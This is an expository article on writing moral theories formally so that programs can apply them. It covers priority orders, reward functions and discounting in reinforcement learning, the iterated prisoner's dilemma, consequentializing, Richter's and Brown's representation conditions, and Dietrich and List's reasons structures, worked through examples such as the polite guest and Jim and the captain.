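# Formal representations of moral theories: priority orders, reward functions and their use in evaluation

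## What does it take to state a moral theory so that a computer can apply it?

A formal representation of a moral theory is a statement of the theory precise enough for a machine to apply. It takes a description of a situation and the available actions, and determines which of those actions are permissible. Philosophers write theories this way to compare them and find exactly where they disagree. Computer scientists do it to build software agents (programs that choose actions) that follow a moral theory at least roughly. Two common forms are a priority order, which ranks the morally relevant properties of an action by importance, and a reward function, which gives a learning agent a number for each thing it does.

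### Three families of moral theory

Most of the theories that people have tried to formalize in these ways belong to three families. A consequentialist judges an act only by its consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, call an act right if no other available act would leave a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone. A deontologist asks whether the act conforms to a moral norm, and typically holds that some acts are forbidden however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Consequentialism requires the killing if only the deaths matter, while most deontologists forbid it. A virtue ethicist starts from character and asks whether the act is honest, kind or just. A virtue is a settled disposition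 to notice, feel and choose in certain ways, so it would be reckless to attribute one to someone because of a single act, according to the same encyclopedia's *Virtue Ethics* (2003).

The families of moral theory often agree on what to do but differ over why. Suppose a woman on her way to a lunch she promised a friend finds a man who has fallen and cannot get up. Nobody else is near, and she will miss the lunch if she stays with him. A utilitarian would tell her to stay because the man's pain outweighs the friend's disappointment, a deontologist because the duty to help is the stronger duty here, and a virtue ethicist because staying is benevolent. They disagree about why the promise matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on other people, and the past fact of having promised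 has no weight of its own. If the friend has forgotten the lunch and will not mind, the utilitarian no longer counts the broken promise as a reason against staying, but the deontologist still may.

Each family of moral theories requires a designer to supply something different. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) set out the requirements for agents that must behave well but need not reason about ethics. A consequentialist designer supplies a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a method for predicting those outcomes. A deontological designer supplies a set of rules. A designer who favours virtue ethics supplies a procedure for weighing competing values. Bench-Capon had to propose such a procedure, having found few if any agents of that kind. In each case, the machine implements only a thin version of the theory. Kant, for example, wanted people to follow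 the moral law for its own sake, which a rule-following program does not do, and any Kantian reasoning behind the program was done by its designer.

### Options, context and rule

To apply a moral theory of any kind, a program needs a list of options, a description of the context, and a rule for reaching a verdict from them.

Writing the list of options already takes some moral judgment, because the list can settle the matter before the theory is applied. If the list for the woman on her way to lunch contains only "stay" and "walk on", a program cannot select the option of phoning her friend and moving the lunch, which would remove most of the conflict.

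The description of the context has to contain every fact to which the rule refers. The promise was made last week, so a camera pointed at the street will not pick it up. Moral words cause even more trouble. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, discuss the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. They point out that nobody has a general definition of harm for a robot to use, since the meaning of harm varies so much between environments.

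For every context, the rule must return the set of permissible options, which may contain several because morality often leaves a choice open. Philosophers call such a rule a rightness function. Moral theories do not always come with a rule that anyone could run. Bench-Capon stresses that the utilitarian principle is a criterion for judging actions rather than a procedure for choosing them, and quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that nobody should expect the calculation to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". A program has only the procedure it was given and cannot fall back on habit and good sense as a person can, so its designer has to decide how far ahead to look and how to handle outcomes that are only probable.

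A priority order for the fallen man needs two properties, "leaves an injured person without help" and "breaks a promise". The designer ranks the first as more serious. Walking on has the first property and staying has only the second, so the program selects staying. A reasons structure is a fuller version of this form that lets the relevant properties vary with context and ranks whole sets of them.

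To express the same judgement as a reward function, the designer assigns a number to each wrong, say −10 for leaving an injured person and −3 for breaking a promise. Staying scores −3 and walking on scores −10, so the program again selects staying.

The two versions can give different verdicts when the case changes. Suppose the woman is carrying keys for four people who are waiting for her, so staying would break four promises. Staying now scores −12 and walking on scores −10, so the numerical version favours walking on. The strict priority order still favours staying, however many promises she would break. Now suppose there is only one promise, and only a 20 per cent chance that the man is hurt. The expected score for walking on is then −2, which beats −3 for staying, while the priority order has no entry for a one-in-five chance of a serious wrong until someone writes one. Numerical scores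 let enough of one consideration outweigh any other, whether or not the designer intended this. A strict order prevents that for whatever it ranks highest, but it does not represent amounts.

Priority orders and reward functions can each express both consequentialist and deontological ideas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a consequentialist can rank violations of rights ahead of every other kind of harm, which puts a priority order inside a theory about outcomes. A designer can also give an agent a negative reward whenever it breaks a rule, regardless of the consequences.

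### States, rewards and policies

The lunch case involves a single choice, but many moral choices come in a series, where what someone does now determines what they can do later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such series. The agent acts, receives a number, and acts again in the new situation. Nobody tells it which action was correct, but over many repetitions it comes to favour the actions that have led to higher totals of these numbers.

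The usual mathematical description of this set-up is a Markov decision process. According to Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a designer must define the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A state is the information available to the agent about its environment at a given step. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a reward is the number it receives in return. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The designer writes the reward function and the agent learns the policy from it, so the designer has to express any moral theory in the reward function, and the theory's effect has to appear in the policy.

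Bench-Capon uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper as an example. Each state specifies whether the agent is alive, how much food it has (none, enough or a surplus), and whether it is summer or winter. In summer the agent can work or play. If it played, in winter it can only ask for food, and it dies if a worker refuses. If it worked, it has a surplus, which it can give away or use for a feast. Possible policies include "work in summer, share in winter" and "work in summer, feast in winter".

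To compare policies the agent needs a single total for rewards that arrive at different times, and this is the purpose of discounting. The designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent gives the future nearly full weight when γ is close to 1 and counts hardly anything except the next reward when γ is close to 0. Suppose the fable's designer gives +1 for playing or feasting, −1 for working and −10 for dying, and ignores everything after the first winter. If no worker will share, playing is worth 1 − 10γ, and working followed by a feast is worth −1 + γ. At γ = 0.9 these values are −8 and −0.1, so the agent should work. At γ = 0.1 they are 0 and −0.9, so it should play, even though it will then starve. The better choice changes at about γ = 0.18, so a parameter that looks like a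 technical setting determines whether the agent is prudent.

Bench-Capon instead settles the summer choice with a priority order taken from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Food belongs to the most basic level, communal feasting to the third, and solitary play to the fifth or at best the fourth. Lower levels come first, so the agent should work, and no discount factor is needed. The winter choice is harder. The idle player's need for food is more basic than the worker's wish to feast, so the worker seems obliged to give. Bench-Capon objects that this ignores the player's own wrong choice, which led to the hunger. The objection applies to the description of the state as much as to the ranking. If a state records only who is hungry now, no rule defined on such states, whether a priority order or a reward function, can treat an idle grasshopper differently from an unlucky one.

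The fable also shows that an agent's best policy can depend heavily on another agent's. If the player can rely on a worker to share, playing is worth 1 and brings no later penalty, so playing is better than working at every discount factor.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments with moral rewards use a much barer case of this dependence. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a lighter outcome for confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. In the abstract version two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

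| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Defecting earns one point more in either case, so a player who cares only about points will defect whatever the other does. Two such players end up with 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

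Each defection also takes 2 points from the other player, who drops from 3 to 1 or from 4 to 2. A player who cooperates therefore gives up 1 point, and the other player gains 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the philosopher David Gauthier gave the game a central place in moral philosophy because each player gains at least as much from others' cooperation as they lose by cooperating themselves.

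In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each can respond to what the other did before. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an experiment by the same three researchers, treats this as a learning problem in which the state is the pair of moves from the previous round. There are four states with two possible moves in each, which gives sixteen policies that involve no chance. An ordinary agent's reward is its own points, while a moral agent's reward is a number computed from a moral rule.

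The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, though later reanalysis suggests that it won partly because of the tournaments' design.

At the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with tit-for-tat scores higher than always defecting. A player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. One who always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + 18 = 22. The totals are equal when the discount factor γ is 0.5, and below that defecting scores higher. The discount factor can also stand for a fixed chance that the game goes on, as the mathematician John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s.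 A factor of 0.9 then means a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each round, and the result fits the familiar observation that people behave better towards those they expect to meet again.

Tit-for-tat has weaknesses. Against a player who always defects, it loses the first round and never makes up the difference. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the pattern.

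### Origins

The work draws on decision theory and game theory, and on machine ethics, the attempt to build moral standards into machines. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. John Harsanyi's work on rational choice and Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, from the 1980s, applied this kind of analysis to moral philosophy. Peter Danielson combined the two fields in *Artificial Morality* (1992), for which he programmed players of such games in the logic programming language Prolog and made each move depend on the opponent's last one. According to Tennant and colleagues, logic-based systems came next, including a prototype adviser on medical ethics by Michael Anderson, Susan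 Anderson and Chris Armen in 2006. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen then introduced the field's usual distinction between top-down systems, which start from explicit principles, and bottom-up systems, which learn from experience, and recommended combining them. In 2016 David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions, and the agents with moral rewards build on that proposal.

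## Can every moral theory be written as a ranking from best to worst?

The simplest moral theory to give a machine would be a list of everything it could do, ranked from best to worst, with an instruction to choose the highest available option. Utilitarianism has this form because it ranks outcomes by their balance of good over bad. Philosophers disagree about how many other theories can be written this way. The answer matters to anyone who builds an agent that maximizes a score, because a score also ranks options from best to worst.

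### The condition for a single ranking

To compare a moral theory with a ranking, we first need to write down the theory's verdicts without its reasons. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) write K for a context and [K] for the set of options available in it. A rightness function R assigns to each context K a set R(K) of permissible options from [K]. If R(K) is empty, every option is wrong and the context is a moral dilemma. For the woman on her way to lunch, [K] contains "stay" and "walk on", and R(K) contains only "stay".

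Now write x ≽ y for "x ranks at least as high as y". A ranking represents the theory if, for every context K,

R(K) = {x in [K] : x ≽ y for every y in [K]}

An option is permissible under such a ranking exactly when it ranks at least as high as every available alternative. Anyone who knows which options a theory permits in one context can build a ranking for that context, but here a single ranking has to work for all contexts.

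A ranking is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. If ≽ is transitive and every option ranks at least as high as itself, it is natural to read ≽ as "at least as good as". Philosophers then say they can consequentialize the theory, meaning they can restate it so that the right option is always the best one.

### Promises as outcomes

In 1993, James Dreier published a method for writing a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes, which Brown quotes in *Consequentialize This* (2011). The method takes whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and builds them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the restated version holds "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that the method works for any plausible theory, and Jennie Louise defended a similar view in 2004. Dreier,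 Portmore and Louise all treat everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including the act itself, as part of the outcome.

A classic utilitarian has no reason to keep a promise like the one about the forgotten lunch, because breaking it would not reduce anyone's pleasure. If a broken promise counts as a bad feature of an outcome, keeping the promise ranks above breaking it, as the deontologist wanted.

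The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a harder case. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. On the common-sense view, he should keep his promise anyway. But if outcomes are ranked by the number of broken promises, he should break it, because one broken promise is better than two. Treating each broken promise as worse does not help, since two are still worse than one. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking differ from person to person. Abe's ranking places the outcome in which he breaks his promise below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs, while a bystander may rank the two outcomes the other way round.

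An absolute prohibition can be written as a ranking by treating violations as infinitely bad. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017), for example, a total ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

Supporters of the recipe have different aims. Portmore is drawn to the idea that an act is right because of how the agent ought to rank its outcome, and hopes to keep that idea without utilitarianism's harsher verdicts. Dreier and Louise think that a theory and its restated version are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. W. D. Ross had already objected in 1939 that this kind of account gets the explanation backwards, since we think broken promises are bad only because breaking them is wrong. His objection does not affect the verdicts, so it is a bigger problem for Portmore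 than for someone who only needs a ranking that a program can use.

We can also build a ranking without relying on the details of the theory, by placing the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. Because the ranking comes directly from the verdicts, this procedure can fail only if verdicts in different contexts require incompatible rankings.

### The cake example

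Some ordinary verdicts require incompatible rankings. In an example that Dietrich and List credit to Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a host offers a guest a plate of cake, and it would be greedy to take the biggest piece.

| Pieces on offer | Permissible choices |
|---|---|
| Big, medium, small | Medium, small |
| Medium, small | Small |

Suppose some ranking gives the verdicts in the first row. The medium piece is permissible there, so it must rank at least as high as every piece on the plate, including itself. Without the big piece, the medium piece still ranks at least as high as every piece that remains, so the ranking still permits it. But it is now the biggest piece, so politeness forbids taking it. Therefore no ranking can give the verdicts in both rows. This includes intransitive rankings, because the argument doesn't assume transitivity.

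Economists would usually call the guest's choices inconsistent, because removing an option the guest would not have taken changes the guest's choice among the others. Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The guest follows the same rule throughout, always leaving the largest piece.

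Some reversals that look similar are less of a threat to rankings. In a story from Luce and Raiffa (1957), a diner chooses fish over steak, then switches to steak after learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and snails. Only good restaurants serve those dishes, so the diner now expects the steak to be better. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish this case from the polite guest's. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which one can describe without mentioning the menu, and the menu only provides evidence about it. A ranking of "good steak", "fish" and "bad steak", together with probabilities, can therefore represent the switch. The guest cares about whether a piece is the largest on offer, which one can't describe without mentioning the other pieces.

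### Exact limits

Dietrich and List adapt a theorem by Marcel Richter from 1971 that separates the rightness functions a ranking can represent from those it cannot. Some relation ≽ represents R if and only if R satisfies this condition:

*Take any context K and any option x available in it. If, for every option y available in K, there is some context in which x is right while y is available, then x is right in K.*

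The two-piece plate violates the condition. Its small and medium pieces are both on the three-piece plate, where the medium piece is right. The condition therefore requires the medium piece to be right on the two-piece plate too, but it is not.

The condition is enough because we can define x ≽ y to hold whenever x is right in some context where y is available. Every option that is right in K then ranks at least as high as everything else in K, and the condition guarantees that no wrong option does.

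The theorem allows strange rankings, including intransitive ones. Brown requires a transitive ranking and so finds tighter limits on which theories can be represented. In Brown's model, any agent i paired with any finite, non-empty set A of possible worlds is a choice situation. Each world in A is the complete outcome of one available act, and Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds that the theory permits i to bring about. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one transitive ordering, comparing every pair of worlds, such that Rᵢ(A) always contains all and only the top-ranked worlds in A. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

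| Condition | Requirement | A theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent neutrality** | Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any agents i and j | Each person must avoid violating rights personally |
| **No moral dilemmas** | Rᵢ(A) is never empty | Absolute prohibitions that can conflict |
| **Dominance** | If x is right and y is wrong in A, then y is wrong in every B that contains both | Doing well enough is permissible |

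The proof builds the ordering from choices between two worlds. World y ranks at least as high as world x if y is right when only x and y are available. Since there are no dilemmas, every pair is comparable. The ordering is also transitive, because if transitivity failed for some three worlds, dominance would make all three wrong when they were available together, which would be a dilemma.

Agent neutrality fails in the promise case because Abe's ranking differs from the bystander's. A single ordering could still represent both rankings if it ordered pairs, each consisting of a world and a person, but Brown replies that such an ordering is never unique. Abe only compares worlds from his own position, so changing how his pairs compare with Bert's need not change any verdict, and many orderings fit equally well. This is a good objection to the claim that there is one thing, the good, that everyone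 ought to maximize. It matters much less to a designer, who can give each agent its own ranking.

Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are a more serious obstacle, because a complete and transitive ordering of a finite set of options always puts at least one at the top. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway. Martin Peterson proposed a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option then ranks below another, so all are wrong, but no set of numbers can express such a ranking.

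The polite guest violates Dominance. Brown's main example against this condition is a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 and 120 are permissible and 80 is not. If the third option produces 60 instead of 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both permissible. The option worth 80 therefore changes from wrong to right, even though the option worth 100 is available and permissible in both cases.

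This theory nevertheless passes Richter's test. If x ≽ y means that x produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as y, then the permissible options are exactly those that stand in this relation to every alternative. The relation is not transitive, because 80 is close enough to 100 and 100 is close enough to 120, but 80 is not close enough to 120. A ranking can therefore capture "good enough" only if rankings don't have to be transitive, whereas no ranking, transitive or not, can capture the cake example.

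Dreier and Portmore defend their claim only for plausible theories, so one could try to dismiss the counterexamples as implausible. Dietrich and List doubt that all of the counterexamples can be dismissed this way. A rule of politeness that many people follow seems especially hard to dismiss.

### Redescribing the options

Neumann (2007) argued in *Choosing and Describing* that Sen's examples depend on descriptions that leave out features crucial to the choice. "The medium piece" may be such a description, because a guest who takes it from a plate of three is being modest, while one who takes it from a plate of two is being greedy. If these are different options, a ranking can put them in different places.

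Dietrich and List give the most thorough form of this reply, which builds the whole context into each option. They replace every option x with a pair ⟨x, K⟩, meaning "x, chosen in context K", so each pair can occur in only one context. Within each context, they rank all the permissible pairs equally and above the impermissible ones. Since no two contexts share an option, their verdicts can never conflict. The method works for every rightness function, with an adjustment for dilemmas, where every available option is wrong. If a dilemma has several options, the relation can leave them unranked against one another, so that none ranks at least as high as all the rest. If it has only one, that option must not rank even as high as itself.

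Because the method cannot fail, applying it to a theory reveals nothing about that theory. A rule could permit the medium piece on odd days of the month and forbid it on even days, and the method would rank the options as easily as it does for politeness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a similar construction makes it logically impossible to violate the usual consistency conditions, so those conditions are no longer interesting. The ranking restates the verdicts without giving a reason for any of them. It is also useless in a new context, because one has to know which options are permissible there before adding them to the ranking.

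Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a more limited redescription. Two choices of the same item count as different options only if they differ in some feature that matters. For the polite guest, that feature is whether the piece is the largest on offer. A two-level ranking is then enough, with every piece that is not the largest on offer above every piece that is. This ranking yields both rows of the table. It also extends to new cases. If the host adds an enormous piece, for example, the big piece becomes permissible.

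Unlike the full redescription, this one can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the host adds a tiny piece to the original three, and the rule now permits the small piece but not the medium one. Neither is the largest piece before or after the addition, so the two-level ranking cannot explain why the medium piece has become impermissible. The redescription is informative because it makes a claim about which feature matters. The explanation comes from that claim, which Dietrich and List prefer to state openly in a reasons structure rather than hide in the names of the options.

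Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original options and apply the norm separately, first removing the options it forbids and then using an ordinary ranking to choose from the rest. The norm removes the big piece from the plate of three and the medium piece from the plate of two, and a ranking that treats all pieces as equal then allows any piece that remains. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this assumes people never break a norm for the sake of something else. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango from the bowl, though they would leave the last pear. The objection is strong if the aim is to describe people, but a designer may want some rules to be this rigid.

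### What this means for an agent with one score

A designer has good practical reasons to want a ranking with numbers attached. Seth Lazar consequentializes a deontological theory to apply decision theory to it, which gives a method for choosing when the facts are uncertain. If each outcome has a number, an agent can multiply each number by the outcome's probability and add up the results. This works poorly if a lie has infinite disvalue, because any act with even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a lie then has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as an act that is certain to lead to one.

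Brown's limits also apply to numerical scores. If an agent gives each option a fixed score and treats the highest-scoring options as permissible, its ranking is complete and transitive, so it can represent neither dilemmas nor violations of dominance. For example, a robot guest might have one score for each piece of cake. If medium and small have equal scores, both above big, and the robot breaks ties at random, it is polite at the plate of three but greedy half the time at the plate of two. If small has the highest score, the robot is polite at both plates, but it never takes the medium piece, even when that is permissible.

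The second robot never does anything wrong, which may be all its designer needs. But anyone who used the same scores to judge other guests would wrongly condemn a person who took the medium piece from a plate of three. A ranking can therefore be good enough for choosing a permissible act without correctly identifying which acts are permissible.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem because a reward function assigns a number to an action in a state, and the state can record what else is on the plate. The designer can then give −1 for taking the largest of several pieces and 0 for taking any other. This is the limited redescription again and, as with the idle grasshopper, it works only if the state contains the relevant feature. The robot can learn to be polite if the state records the weight of each piece on the plate, but if it records only that there is cake, taking the medium piece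 earns the same reward from either plate.

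## How can a theory be written as the properties that matter and their weight?

The polite guest's rule is easy to state once we can mention the property "is the largest piece on offer". Dietrich and List use properties like this one to represent each moral theory as a reasons structure, a pair that specifies which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which. They had already used the same form in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) to explain and predict what people choose. The properties in that version motivate the chooser, while those in the moral version make an option right or wrong.

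### Properties, relevance and weight

Dietrich and List attach properties to an option in a context rather than to an option alone. This gives three kinds of property. On a restaurant menu, "vegetarian" is an option property, because a dish that is vegetarian on one menu is vegetarian on every menu. "Comes from a menu with at least two dishes" is a context property, because either every dish on a menu has it or none does. "Has the most calories on the menu" is a relational property, because it depends on both the dish and the menu.

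The relevance function N assigns to each context K the set N(K) of properties that matter there. If two contexts share all their context properties, the same properties must matter in both, so any change in what matters has to come from some difference between the situations. N(x, K) stands for the relevant properties that option x has in K. The weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties, and S ⊵ T means that S weighs at least as much as T. The permissible options are then

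R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

To apply the formula, a program lists the properties of each available option, drops those that do not matter in this context, and compares each option's remaining properties with those of every option, including itself. For the cake, the only relevant property is "largest on offer", and the empty set outweighs the set containing that property, so for both plates the program gives the polite verdict against taking the largest piece.

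### Three theories about distributing welfare

Dietrich and List illustrate the method with a planner who chooses how to distribute welfare in a society. Suppose the society consists of Ann, Ben and Cal, each entitled to 6 units, and the planner has three options.

| Distribution | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Entitlements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lopsided** | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 1 |
| **Even** | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 3 |
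| **Lean** | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 3 |

For utilitarianism, the relevant properties all have the form "total welfare is w", and a higher total outweighs a lower one. The set {total welfare is 30} outweighs {total welfare is 25} and {total welfare is 20}, so only Lopsided is permissible.

Under the entitlement-satisfaction theory, the planner should satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible. The relevant properties are "Ann's entitlement is met" and the same for Ben and Cal, and one set of these properties weighs at least as much as another if it contains at least as many. Even and Lean have three each and Lopsided has one, so Even and Lean are both permissible. The planner may therefore choose Lean although everyone is better off under Even. Dietrich and List suggest breaking ties by the total amount by which people fall short of their entitlements, but neither distribution leaves anyone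 short, so the tie remains.

Satisficing utilitarianism has one relevant property, "total welfare is at least 0.8 times as great as in every alternative", and the set containing it outweighs the empty set. Lopsided has the greatest total welfare, 30, so the threshold is 0.8 × 30 = 24. Lopsided and Even reach it, so they are permissible, but Lean falls short.

Now suppose that Ann is entitled to 20 units because of her hard work, while Ben and Cal are entitled to 5 each. Lopsided then satisfies all three entitlements and the other distributions satisfy two, so the entitlement theory permits only Lopsided. The distributions haven't changed, but whether they satisfy Ann's entitlement depends on the context. The satisficing property depends on the menu, since Lean becomes permissible if Lopsided is unavailable. A transitive ranking of two sets of properties can express this idea of "good enough",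 although no transitive ranking of the distributions can.

### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams published a case in 1973 about whether it matters who does the killing. In Dietrich and List's version, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people. He offers to spare nine of them if Jim, who is passing by, kills the other one. Dietrich and List write each option as the number of deaths and the killer, so Jim's options are ⟨1, Jim⟩ and ⟨10, Captain⟩.

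The properties are either option properties, such as "the number of deaths is n", or relational properties, such as "the chooser does the killing". The second example is relational because ⟨10, Captain⟩ has it when the captain is choosing but not when Jim is.

If a theory only minimizes deaths, only the number of deaths matters. One death ranks above ten, so Jim must accept the offer. If a theory forbids killing by the chooser, it also matters whether the chooser kills, and any set of properties that includes killing by the chooser ranks below any set that does not. Jim then compares {1 death, chooser kills} with {10 deaths} and must decline. The same would be true if the captain were about to kill a thousand people. The captain may not kill the ten either, because for him that option includes killing by the chooser.

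Many people who reject killing one person to save a few would accept it to save enough people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, killing an innocent person to save two others is presumably wrong, while killing one to save a billion is presumably permissible. A designer can include this in the weighing relation by letting {1 death, chooser kills} outweigh {n deaths} whenever n is large enough, but has to choose the threshold for n.

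In Dietrich and List's version of the ban, no set of properties that includes killing by the chooser weighs at least as much as any set, even itself. So if Jim had to kill either one person or two, neither option would be permissible, and a program in his place would have nothing permissible to select. The program's designer could instead rank such sets by the number of deaths. The program would then kill one person, but it would also classify that killing as permissible, which someone who believes in moral dilemmas would deny.

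### Classifying theories

Dietrich and List use reasons structures to define six distinctions that philosophers usually draw informally. Utilitarianism, as written above, falls into all six classes in this table.

| Class | Condition | A theory outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialist** | Only option properties are relevant | Entitlement satisfaction |
| **Universalist** | The same properties are relevant in every context | Welfare matters in some societies and entitlements in others |
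| **Agent-neutral** | Who is choosing makes no difference | The ban on killing by the chooser |
| **Monistic** | Each option has exactly one relevant property | Entitlement satisfaction |
| **Teleological** | The weighing relation is transitive, and every set weighs at least as much as itself | The ban on killing by the chooser |
| **Atomistic** | Adding the same properties to two sets never changes which weighs more | An act's illegality counts against it in some cases and for it in others |

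In this framework, whether a theory is consequentialist depends on which properties matter, and whether it is teleological depends on how those properties compare. Philosophers often treat the two terms as the same idea, as the usual definition of consequentializing does. Dietrich and List show the difference with an example based on the work of Larry Temkin. A planner can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. In the example, these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare, respectively.

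Suppose we think that preventing the considerable impairments is better than the cure, and that preventing the slight impairments is better than preventing the considerable ones, because of the totals. Suppose we also think that the cure is better than preventing the slight impairments, because it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others so little. These judgements form a cycle, and Temkin takes such cases as evidence that "better than" is not transitive. Dietrich and List instead add a relational property, "disrespectful", which an option has if someone loses far more from it than anyone would lose from some available alternative. Preventing the slight impairments has this property only when the cure is available. They then rank every set of properties without disrespect above every set with it, and rank by total welfare otherwise. This gives all three judgements with a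 transitive relation, so the theory is teleological but not consequentialist. When all three options are available, it ranks preventing the considerable impairments first.

Atomism can greatly reduce a programmer's work. Ten properties that an option may or may not have can form 1,024 sets. In the simplest atomistic theory, each property has a fixed positive or negative weight and the weight of a set is the sum, so the programmer only has to choose ten numbers. A holistic theory may need a separate judgement about many of the sets. Jonathan Dancy, a prominent defender of holism, gives the example of illegality. The fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest if the law interferes in private life where it should not. A fixed weight for "illegal" cannot represent both cases, because it would have to be negative in the first and positive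 in the second.

### How egoism changes class

A theory's class can depend on how someone writes it down. Under ethical egoism, each person should do what is best for themselves. Of the three distributions, Ann would have to choose Lopsided, which gives her 20 units, while Ben and Cal would each have to choose Even.

Egoism can be encoded in two ways that give the same verdicts. In the first, the relevant properties have the form "Ann's welfare is w" for Ann and "Ben's welfare is w" for Ben. These are option properties, so egoism is consequentialist, but different properties matter for different people, so it is also relativist. In the second, the relevant properties for everyone have the form "the chooser's welfare is w". The same properties matter in every context, so egoism is universalist, but whether an option has them depends on who is choosing, so it is not consequentialist.

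Egoism is a standard example of an agent-relative theory. In the first encoding, it is agent-relative because the relevant properties vary with the agent, and in the second, because a relevant property refers to the chooser. A test that checks for only one of these features would miss egoism's agent-relativity in the other encoding.

More generally, Dietrich and List prove that any theory with a reasons structure has a universalist version that gives the same verdicts. That version may need context or relational properties, and so may not be consequentialist. A theory may have no consequentialist version at all, and the polite guest's rule has none unless we redescribe the pieces of cake.

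The weights can also vary with the chooser. Suppose Alf has a son, Alfie, and Bert has a son, Bertie. Each father should promote the welfare of both boys but count his own son's welfare double. They can give Alfie 5 units and Bertie 2, or Alfie 3 and Bertie 5. Alf scores these options 12 and 11, so he should choose the first, while Bert scores them 9 and 13 and should choose the second. A designer can write a separate weighing relation for each father, or keep a single relation and use properties such as "the chooser's child has welfare w". Dietrich and List show that a single relation is always enough if the context properties that change the weights are not already among the relevant properties.

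### Uncertain outcomes

The simple priority order for the fallen man had no entry for a one-in-five chance that he was hurt. A reasons structure can include one, because its options can be gambles and its properties can describe their risks. Dietrich and List give the example of deciding whether to build a flood barrier.

| | No flood | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −100 | −100 |
| **Do not build** | 0 | −1,000 |

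If the relevant property is an option's best possible payoff, not building is right, because its best payoff is 0, compared with −100 for building. If the aim is to minimize the greatest possible regret, building is right. Regret is the difference between the actual payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances, and it can reach 900 for not building but only 100 for building. If the relevant property is the expected payoff, building is right when the probability of a flood is above 10 per cent. Unlike the rule about best payoffs, the regret rule is not consequentialist, because an option's regret depends on what else was available.

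### Which properties may count?

How many theories have a reasons structure depends on which properties we allow. Dietrich and List call the allowed ones admissible, and prove that a rightness function has a reasons structure if and only if it satisfies this condition:

*Take any context K and any option x available in it. Suppose that, for every option y available in K, there is some context in which an option with exactly the admissible properties that x has in K is right while an option with exactly those that y has in K is available. Then x is right in K.*

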